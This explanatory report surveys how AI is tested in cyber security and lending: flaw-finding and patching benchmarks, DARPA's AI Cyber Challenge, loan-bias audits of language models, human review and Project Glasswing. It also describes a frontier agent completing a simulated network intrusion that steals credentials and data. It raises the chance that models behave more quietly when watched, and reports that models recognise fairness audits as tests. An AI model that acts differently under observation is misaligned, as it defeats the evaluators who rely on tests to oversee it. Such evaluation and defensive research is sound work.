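These results are too old to show what current models can do. *SecCodePRM* (2026) still uses PrimeVul, but it also tests models on fragments of code from SVEN, a smaller collection with more accurate labels. On SVEN, larger general-purpose models did better than small ones but still missed many flaws. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task did best. None of these results measures how far the gap has closed for frontier models. Fragments of code are also hard for any reader to judge, because a flaw may depend on code elsewhere in the program.

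### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Newer systems can run a program, send it inputs and see whether it crashes, rather than judging a function from its text alone. A crash proves that something is wrong. One way to find crashes is fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs until one makes it fail.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested AI cyber-defence systems in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs written in C and Java. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that the language models couldn't have seen them in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

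A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch that repaired it, and faster submissions earned more. Submitting many wrong answers reduced a system's score. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs that all the other teams had found, so a patch that stopped only one crash was likely to fail.

Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* from ARPA-H, the health research agency that ran the competition with DARPA. That is 86% and 68% of the 63 planted flaws. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the day of the announcement, gives 77% and 61% because it counts 70 known flaws instead of 63. All three versions describe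 the same combined results, so a company that installed one of the systems should expect it to find fewer flaws.

The slides give a cost of about $152 per successful task. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because a "success" could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a report that linked them, and several teams could each earn one for the same flaw. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure is too high for a company running a single system, because it includes the spending of seven teams that did the same work. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the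 systems.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how much the AI had contributed. Some of them work for Kudu Dynamics, which coordinated the reporting of newly found flaws for the competition, so they are not fully independent of it. They ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java). The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, mostly thanks to language models. Fifteen of those 22 were in tasks where the system was told which lines of code had just changed. This suggests that such systems may be more useful for checking new code before release than for searching a large old program.

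The final ranking is a poor guide to which system is best at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability. One of the programs needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. A company would also care about crashes, but it could fix a full disk far more easily than a system that can't detect flaws.

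One part of the competition resembled alert triage. The organisers sent the systems 13 warnings from tools that scan code for possible flaws, eight of them real and five false. Three teams accepted a warning mainly when they had an input that triggered the flaw, and so had no way to reject the false ones. Two teams that let a language model judge all the warnings got ten and nine right. Calling every warning real would have got eight right, and 13 warnings are too few to show that the models were any better than that.

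### Patches that stop the crash but not the flaw

A tester can check a patch by rerunning the input that used to crash the program, and the patch passes if the program no longer crashes. A security team that relies on this check may mark the flaw as fixed and move on, so a bad patch that passes can do the same harm as a wrongly closed alert.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a command has 15 or more inputs, mruby is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't, and a later part of the program then read memory it shouldn't have. An AI agent added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar command still triggered the flaw. With some inputs, the program now used the wrong values and returned a wrong answer without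 any warning. The human programmers had corrected the condition itself.

Rerunning a patched program's existing tests helps only if those tests cover the affected behaviour. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass all such tests and still let an attacker reach the flaw by another route. Experts who read a patch usually judge it reliably, but there are too many known flaws for them to read every patch.

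Meta (2025) tried to automate more of the checking with AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 flaws that fuzzing had found in real C and C++ programs. Its method has three steps:

1. Build the patched program and run the input that used to crash it.
2. Fuzz the patched program for ten minutes to look for other crashes.
3. Run the patched program and the human-repaired version on the same inputs, and compare the values inside them after the repaired code has run.

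On 113 of the simpler flaws, the models Meta tested passed the first step about 60% of the time, but only 5% to 11% of their patches passed all three steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the first step 61.1% of the time and all three 5.3% of the time. Meta used a basic patching program that could change only one function at a time, and these models are now old.

The third step, an automated comparison, also makes mistakes. Security experts read 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing and accepted only five. The comparison passed all five, but it also passed seven that the experts rejected. It correctly rejected the other 32, which would leave reviewers with almost three quarters fewer patches to read. Because the sample contained only five good patches, the true rate of wrongful rejection is uncertain and could be as high as 45%.

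PatchBench is a newer, harder benchmark with 213 tasks from 32 real projects. The faulty code is always outside the chain of functions listed in the crash report. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that a model couldn't just repeat a published patch. They then used fuzzing to find more inputs that triggered each flaw, and checked whether the program patched by the agent gave the same output on harmless inputs as a correctly repaired one. The agent's patch also had to pass the project's own tests.

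| Harness and model | Original crash gone | All known crashes gone | Program also behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |

Across all 11 agents, testing only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. It also missed most of the improvement between models. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.9 points better than GPT-5 at stopping the original crash, but almost 16 points better under the full check. A company that tested only the original crash might have concluded that the newer model was not worth paying for.

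PatchBench's best result of 59.2% is far above Meta's 5% to 11%, but the gap doesn't measure progress on the same task, because PatchBench's agents could search and edit the whole program, while Meta's basic tool could not. PatchBench also compares only the program's final output, while Meta compared values inside the program, which Shen and colleagues note may reject a good patch that reaches the right result in a different way. Raising the spending limit for PatchBench's agents from $5 per task to as much as $25 barely improved the results, and 67 of the tasks were solved by none of the 11 agents.

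Models can also score higher on patching tests by remembering published patches. On an older benchmark of 300 public flaws, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.3% of tasks. Shen and colleagues compared patches from three agents with the patches that human programmers had published, and on average 25% were nearly the same. The figure was 11% when the models worked without an agent's tools and saw only the affected code. A close match doesn't prove that a model remembered the patch, since some flaws have one obvious repair. But a company's private code has no published patches to remember, so agents may patch it less well than their scores on public flaws suggest.

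A strict check can also leave testers unsure whether a fix is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI-written fixes for ordinary bugs that had all passed the usual tests on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 wrong fixes. Comparing each fix's behaviour with that of the human fix flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged fixes and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. Those 51 behaved differently from the human fixes, but nobody had written down which behaviour was intended. For the same reason, some patches that fail PatchBench's comparison may be acceptable.

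Attackers will try inputs that testers did not find. *P2Patch* (2026) treated each accepted patch as a new target and looked for a way round it. Across 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacks got past accepted patches in 41% of runs. The system then added each successful attack to its test and wrote a better patch. This raised the results on two measures of protection from 78% to 85% and from 42% to 63%, using security checks held back until the end. Many weaknesses remained, so ten minutes of fuzzing is a low standard for software that criminals will examine for months.

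*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study in which about 12% of human-written security patches were defective, with 7% failing to fully fix the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, about 16% of the winning system's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a published patch may have defects that nobody has found yet. Still, the best systems appear much closer to human programmers than the 41% from *P2Patch* might suggest.

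Simpler agents did worse on the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running a 2025 model, the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts found that 20 of them were wrong. The agent's work cost about $120 and the expert review took one person a week, so a company that counts only the agent's work will greatly underestimate the cost of AI patching.

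### A simulated attack on a company network

Defenders also need to know what an attacker could do with AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task, in which an AI agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords or other credentials, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works.

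The agent uses a simple harness with standard tools for security testing. In the runs that the paper analyses, the agent could process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words), enough to try many approaches. It earns credit for each milestone it reaches.

In 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from Anthropic, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. The later version may well be better, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts overall. It matters more that both versions completed the attack at all, because a single complete attack shows that the model has every skill the task requires.

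In the simulated network, however, no security team investigates suspicious activity or disconnects a machine during the attack, and the agent loses no credit for actions that would set off alarms. In this respect, the network resembles that of a small company where nobody checks the security logs. The results are a direct warning to such a company, although its network may be easier or harder to break into than the simulated one.

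The effect on a company with working defences depends on how often those defences interrupt an attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps carries an independent 5% chance that the defenders notice and stop the attack. The chance of completing all 32 unnoticed is then 0.95^32, or about 19%. An agent that succeeds in 60% of attempts on the undefended network would succeed in about 12% of attempts on the defended one. If it attacked ten companies with the same defences, it would have about a 70% chance of breaking into at least one.

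The real chance of detection could be much higher or lower than 5%, and the steps wouldn't be independent. An agent that tries hundreds of passwords on one machine may set off an alarm immediately, whereas one that has stolen an administrator's password may look like an ordinary employee for the rest of the attack. The simulation also can't show whether a model would act more quietly if it had evidence that someone was watching. To find out, testers would have to add monitoring and defenders to the network and record when the defenders first noticed the agent.

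### Analysts working with AI

Most security teams use AI to help analysts, so the AI's performance alone only partly shows how useful it is to them. Microsoft ran its own phishing trial and sells the agent as part of Security Copilot, which is good reason to examine the trial's headline measure, malicious emails found per minute.

That measure can improve even if analysts miss more attacks, as long as they work fast enough. A team with a long queue may accept this, because it also misses attacks in emails that nobody reads. But a team that clears its queue every day gains little safety from working faster and should care more about the share of attacks it catches.

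The trial's other figures can help estimate how good the agent's warnings need to be. Suppose a team receives 100 malicious emails and the agent wrongly calls 20 of them harmless. In the trial, analysts missed 46% of malicious emails after a wrong verdict and 17% without the agent. At those rates, they would miss about nine of the 20 emails instead of three, or roughly six more.

To offset these six misses, the agent has to help analysts catch more of the 80 emails it correctly flags. If analysts working alone would also miss 17% of those, or about 14, the agent's warnings have to reduce that number to below eight. That seems achievable, since a correct warning tells the analyst where to look. But if the agent wrongly cleared 40 of the 100 emails, it would cause about 12 extra misses. Analysts working alone would miss only about ten of the other 60, so even if the agent's warnings prevented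 all ten of those misses, the team would catch fewer attacks with the agent than without it, however much time it saved.

This calculation assumes that analysts read every email. If nobody reads the ones the agent closes, as happens in the product, the team misses all 20 threats in the first example. An outside organisation's trial would be more convincing if it tested the agent in this form and counted the attacks among the closed emails.

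### Independent tests of security products

In its ATT&CK Evaluations, the American non-profit research organisation MITRE tests commercial security products by imitating the methods of known hacker groups, and publishes what each product detected. The results are a useful check on vendors' own trials and claims, because MITRE chooses the attack and uses the same one on every product.

MITRE doesn't rank the products, so vendors choose which results to add up and present, and several can advertise a perfect score from the same round. One vendor may count any record of the attacker's activity as a detection, while another counts only alerts that explain what the attacker did. This difference matters because an analyst on a night shift will probably see an alert but not search through the records.

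Even a perfect score under the stricter definition covers only the attack that MITRE staged. The steps of one attack are closely connected, so a product that recognises the attacker's main tool may detect dozens of steps for that single reason and then miss a different attacker entirely. If a product detects all 80 steps of an exercise, evaluators therefore cannot use the rule of three to conclude that it misses at most about 4% of such steps, because the rule assumes that the tests are independent.

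Detection rates also measure only sensitivity, the share of attacks that a detector catches. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 100% detection rate for a detector like the one in Axelsson's example, even though about 98% of that detector's alarms were false. To gauge the number of false alarms, a buyer can run the product on the company's own network for a few weeks and count the alerts. If no attack is under way, nearly all of them will be false.

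## Controlled experiments on credit, insurance and fraud decisions

A lender can test a credit model by sending it the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and seeing whether the answers differ. The lender doesn't need to know which applicants would repay, which nobody knows for certain. In a staged network attack, by contrast, the tester knows which events a detector should flag. Economists developed the lender's method, called the paired-application audit, for hiring. They sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts.

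With a language model, testers can repeat the experiment thousands of times. They keep the income, debts and loan amount the same and change either a protected trait (one that the law forbids lenders to use, such as race or sex) or a proxy for it, such as a name or city. They then calculate:

gap = average of (answer for one version − answer for the other version)

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers either turn this randomness down or ask repeatedly.

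An average can hide unequal treatment. If a model charges half of the Black applicants half a percentage point more than identical white applicants, and charges the rest half a point less, the average gap is zero even though race changed every Black applicant's rate. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) avoids this problem by also counting how many applications got a different interest rate when the applicant's race was changed.

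### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran an early audit of this kind at Lehigh University and Babson College. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They invented the scores because the public data omit the real ones. In April 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

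GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, or about 255 more refusals in 3,000 pairs. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Being Black had the same effect as a credit score about 120 points lower for approvals and about 30 points lower for interest rates. The approval figure is so large partly because the model gave credit scores little weight, with 61 extra points raising the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points. The gaps in approvals and interest rates were both larger for riskier loans. With a credit score of 654 and a loan of average size, a Black borrower would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years than an identical white borrower.

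All eight models in the study, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so their approval rates could differ little by race. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered 74% of the requests describing a Black applicant but nearly all of those describing a white one. A lender that counted only the model's answers would miss this difference.

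Lenders wouldn't normally tell a model the applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that most people perceive as Black or white, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates. These smaller gaps are better estimates of what a real applicant might have faced, though names may also suggest wealth or social class.

Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each question removed the approval gap but only about 60% of the interest rate gap, which fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws worked less well. Bowen and colleagues tested both instructions on applications that stated the applicant's race, so the results don't show whether either would remove the smaller gap caused by names. The first instruction also lowered the rates for white applicants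 by 0.11 points, so a lender that used it would have to recheck its prices.

The researchers did not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf language model for underwriting. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions about granting mortgages. More recently, *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms have begun using language-model agents alongside loan officers. The agents it tested answer an officer's questions about an applicant's documents and do not approve loans.

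### Audits of newer models

Newer models produce smaller gaps, and some of the gaps favour Black applicants. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate a $10,000 loan application from someone with an income of $50,000 and a credit score of 680. The application had 32 versions, which varied the applicant's sex, race, age, citizenship and education, and each model rated every version ten times from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones on average, and women 0.53 points higher than men. White men without degrees averaged 75.9, about three points less than Black women with degrees. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and rated Black applicants lower than white ones.

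Whether a one-point gap matters depends on the lender's cut-off. The application scored 77.3 on average, so a one-point difference could decide the outcome at a cut-off of 77 but would rarely do so at 50. Chupilkin tested only one set of finances and so could not tell whether the gap grows for riskier applicants, as it did in the Lehigh study.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used names instead of labels. They combined 12 invented credit files with 40 names and gave them to five current models, which rated applicants, approved or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. They did the same for hiring and medical triage. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant gap in any of their 36 comparisons. Without that correction, about two would look significant by chance.

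To check whether their test could have detected a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran planted penalties of known size in the medical rankings. They measured a planted penalty of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect penalties of 0.10 places or less. In lending, they ruled out a rating gap as large as one an earlier study had found in charitable aid, but not a ranking penalty as large as the one found there. The rating result is more relevant to lenders, who usually judge applications one at a time.

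The same study shows how easily an audit can go wrong. When the researchers reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. More of the Black names had been attached to weak applications, and comparing the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01 points.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also found no gap in approvals when Google's Gemma-3-12B assessed applications with typically Black or white names. However, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding race and gender to decision scenarios shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 98%. This average ignores direction, so it doesn't measure how much one group was favoured over another, but the paper also reports that some groups got more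 favourable answers overall.

The choice of cue may explain some of the disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group produced gaps that differed in size and even in direction. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

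A lender therefore can't rely on published audits to judge whether its own system is fair. It could test pairs made from its own applications, using its own prompt and the cues its files contain. *What's in a Name?* (2024) recommends name-based audits as a routine check that takes few resources before a model's release, but warns that they aren't a comprehensive test for bias.

### Insurance claims and suspicious deposits

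Changing a relevant fact in an insurance claim may require a different answer, whereas the answer in a fairness audit should stay the same when the trait changes. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests this with 3,780 car, property and health claims, many of which are copies of another claim with selected facts changed. Six language models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, who reviewed a sample of about a tenth of the claim families, decided correctly 96.8% of the time.

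The models did much better on the individual checks that make up a claim, such as whether the customer had disclosed a fact truthfully, with a highest accuracy of 95.5%. But an average claim requires about 23 checks. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all 23 right only about 35% of the time (0.955^23 ≈ 0.35). The best actual result was 36.9%. An insurer that sees only the accuracy for single checks could greatly overestimate how many claims the model handles without a mistake.

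Accuracy also varied by type of claim. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, made the right payout decision in 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical claims, so a health insurer that relied on its overall score would overestimate its accuracy. Real claims may be harder still, because the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write files that contained the evidence for every check, whereas a real customer may forget an invoice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the six models tested, which may have given it an advantage.

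Toles and colleagues, some of whom work for the mortgage technology vendor Tidalwave, tested a task closer to fraud screening. They added deposits to artificial bank statements and asked seven models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". Only the sender's name suggested where the money came from. The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits from senders with English names and 74.0% of those from senders with non-English names. They flagged 92.4% when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, and 52.9% when the same names were written in Latin letters.

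The question encourages guessing whatever the name, since almost any deposit could come from abroad, yet three of the models never flagged English names. A borrower whose sister in Ohio helped with the down payment might have to document the gift because of her name. The experiment does not show how often loan officers would act on such a flag.

Changing only one item in a file can also miss indirect effects. A customer's country may influence where she sends money, and a money-laundering detector may react to those transfers even if it ignores the country. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) tries to separate these effects by estimating how the trait changes other data in the file. The paper uses simulated transactions and stresses that its results for particular countries are only illustrations, so those results are not evidence of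 bias at any bank.

### What repayment records leave out

Many lenders still use classical credit models and usually validate them on past loans. Those records leave out refused applicants, so validation can miss serious errors in a small group.

In an invented example, a lender receives 9,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and approves everyone its model scores at 600 or above. In both groups, 90% of applicants would repay. The model has less information about group B, perhaps because many of its members moved to the country recently, so it gives low scores to a larger share of that group's reliable applicants.

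| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 7,695 | 630 | 8,325 |
| Approved, would default | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Refused, would repay | 405 | 270 | 675 |
| Refused, would default | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Correct decisions | 93.5% | 71.0% | 91.3% |
| Default rate among approved | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

The model wrongly refuses 30% of the reliable applicants in group B, against 5% in group A. Its overall accuracy is still 91.3% because group B is small. The lender can't calculate even that figure, since it never learns whether the 1,475 applicants it refused would have repaid. It sees only that approved borrowers from group B default slightly more often, and might wrongly conclude that the model approves them too readily.

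The lender could find the error by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 50 of those from group B, about 39 would repay. It still shouldn't lower the cut-off for everyone in group B, because about 23% of the refused applicants would default and lending to all of them would probably lose money. The lender needs better information, such as records of rent payments, to tell the 270 reliable applicants from the other 80.

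*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 approved personal loans from a large US financial technology platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. As a result, loans to men and Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that the platform offered these borrowers relatively favourable prices.

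A paired audit that changed only the applicant's sex or race would have missed this error, because the platform's model used neither trait and would have given both versions of an application the same score. Coots and colleagues show that including sex and race in the model could correct the error. Lenders leave these traits out to comply with fair lending laws, so giving the same score to applications that differ only in sex or race can conflict with estimating each group's risk accurately.

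Repayment records are also always somewhat out of date. Bowen and colleagues chose applications from 2022 partly so that they could follow two years of repayments. If unemployment rises after a lender has validated its model, more borrowers will default at every score. If the default rate among approved borrowers in the example rose from 2.3% to 5%, the lender would have about 426 defaults instead of 200, even if the model still ranked applicants in the right order. A cut-off of 600 would then be too low, even though the original test was done correctly.

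### Whether human review catches the errors

Many companies have staff review AI advice and expect them to catch bad recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

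First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. In the lending part, each borrowed 100 units of game money, which grew to 300, and could then return any amount of it. The bankers later chose whom to lend to in each of 12 pairs of applicants. They saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned money according to how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff made similar choices between job applicants, who had done timed sums.

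About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Overriding the advice this often didn't remove the bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women somewhat. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Advice that people often reject can still change the overall result if it changes some of the close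 decisions. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Overriding the advice didn't improve the professionals' earnings either. Those with AI advice earned no more than those without it, and most would have earned more by always following it. However, the AI models appear to have been trained on data from the same 528 people the professionals were judging. Like benchmark contamination, this may have made the advice better than it would have been for new applicants.

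The experiment may also underestimate what reviewers can contribute. The professionals saw the same six facts as the generic AI, so they had little to add except their own judgement and preferences. A real loan officer can phone an applicant to ask about a gap in her income. HIIG, a German research institute, argues that human judgement is especially important in ambiguous credit cases like this. Unlike with a real loan, a borrower in the game could keep all the money without damaging his credit record. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants found the exercise relevant to their work but questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

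Reviewers can correct wrong entries in a list more easily than missing ones. When Toles and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list certain transactions in a bank statement, it included wrong ones in 36.7% of the questions but never left out a correct one. A loan officer could correct such a list by checking only the transactions on it, without rereading the whole statement. The researchers then had the model rate its confidence in each transaction and kept only those with the highest rating. This reduced the share of questions with wrong transactions to 29.3%, but the list now left out a correct transaction in 3.3% of questions. Overall accuracy improved, but an officer who checks only the list would not catch the omissions.

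Asking the model again is a poor substitute for review. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with a second set of documents if it had got it wrong, rather than right, with the first.

### Algorithms compared with unaided people

Human lenders treat applicants unequally too. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they dealt with the same loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller, but the gaps in cost were slightly larger. This is an association in real lending data, not an experimental result, so the lenders or borrowers may have differed in other ways.

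*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated systems that didn't use race. Differences in measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. Some of the remaining one to two percentage points probably reflected risks the researchers couldn't observe. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was much larger, at 8.5 points, when it was told the applicant's race. When it could infer race only from names, its gap was 1.3 points, about the same as the unexplained gap among human lenders.

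Language models can also pick up real differences in risk. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on the Lehigh study, compared GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates with the outcomes of 1,000 real loans. The model, which didn't know the borrowers' race, suggested rates that predicted late payments better than the premiums lenders had charged over the market rate. But once the researchers accounted for credit scores, the model's rates no longer added significantly to the prediction, so a lender that already had the scores would have gained little from the model. The comparison covered only approved loans, so it couldn't test the model's refusals.

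## Field evidence from companies and security teams

A company's experience with AI can reveal problems that a test leaves out, such as a security team receiving more correct warnings than it can act on. Experimenters choose their cases and know most of the right answers, while a company has to deal with the AI's output on whatever cases arise, using the staff it has.

### What financial firms told regulators

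In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that frontier models could already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The FCA then asked firms how they were using such models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and published a summary of their answers on 2 September.

Firms told the FCA that the value they got depended less on the model than on the harness, a term the FCA uses to include governance and human oversight as well as software. Without a good harness, models could produce many findings that were technically possible but hard to validate, prioritise or act on. For example, a model might correctly report that a program crashes when it opens a four-gigabyte file. But an attacker can't use the flaw if another program first rejects any file above ten megabytes. A reviewer has to know how the firm's systems fit together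 to see this.

Repair was the other bottleneck, because even where experts rejected a substantial share of the findings, the genuine ones could put heavy pressure on the engineers who write, test and install patches. Some firms started with small, targeted trials to find out where their own procedures would cause delays.

Firms also found that severity ratings for single flaws could mislead them, because models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. A web page that reveals user names and a login form that allows unlimited guesses may each seem harmless, but together they let an attacker try passwords on real accounts. Several firms now base more of their patching decisions on how much disruption a whole attack would cause.

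The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a companion article published the same day, summarises discussions in a forum where firms share information about these models. It concludes, more mildly than the FCA, that the benefits "may depend as much on harness design" as on the model. It describes scanning systems in which several AI agents, each specialised in one type of flaw, compare findings before showing them to staff. This reduced low-value work for engineers, but agents that use the same model may share its mistakes.

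A harness also determines what the model may see. Source code, lists of equipment and descriptions of security controls help a model judge which flaws matter, but they would also help an attacker who broke into the harness. Firms therefore tend to run the models in isolated copies of their systems instead of the live ones. A firm that withholds its most sensitive code gets less useful findings about that code.

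Neither regulator says how many firms took part or gives measurements of one model in different harnesses. Published tests give mixed results on how much the harness matters. A better harness made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting flaws, but on PatchBench the model mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in two harnesses, and much better than the older GPT-5 when both used the same harness. Both harnesses were well-developed coding tools, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a firm connects a model to its systems badly.

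### Why a better flaw-finder may not make a firm safer

A benchmark for finding flaws usually ends when the model reports one. But a company is no safer until someone has confirmed the flaw and written, tested and installed a patch.

Suppose a company's software has 400 flaws, and its staff have 1,000 hours each quarter to deal with them. Checking a finding takes two hours, and repairing a real flaw takes another eight. Model X finds 320 of the flaws and Model Y finds 200, so X scores higher on a benchmark that counts flaws found. But X also reports 320 false findings, compared with 50 from Y.

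| | Model X | Model Y | Model X with a better harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 320 | 200 | 320 |
| False findings | 320 | 50 | 32 |
| Staff hours per repair, including checks | 12 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Repairs per quarter | 83 | 95 | 98 |

The company repairs more flaws with the model that came second than with X. Adding a harness that tests each of X's findings and discards most of the false ones puts X slightly ahead, but the difference is still small because staff time limits how many flaws the company can repair with either model. Doubling staff time would double the repairs in all three cases.

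The benchmark score still has some value. X may find one very dangerous flaw that Y misses, and repairing it could matter more than a dozen ordinary repairs if staff can pick it out from 640 findings. The score is also more informative about attackers, who don't have to repair anything and may need only one usable flaw.

### Project Glasswing, from report to patch

The best public data on this bottleneck come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs.

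A model first reports a possible flaw in one of the open-source programs. One of six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic then tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives early results. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals Anthropic reported for 22 May in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since updated its dashboard to 2 November.

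| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Who checked the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Nobody; this is the models' own output |
| Reviewed | – | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | – | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported after review | – | 1,862 | Outside security firms |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | Nobody before the report |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Mixed |
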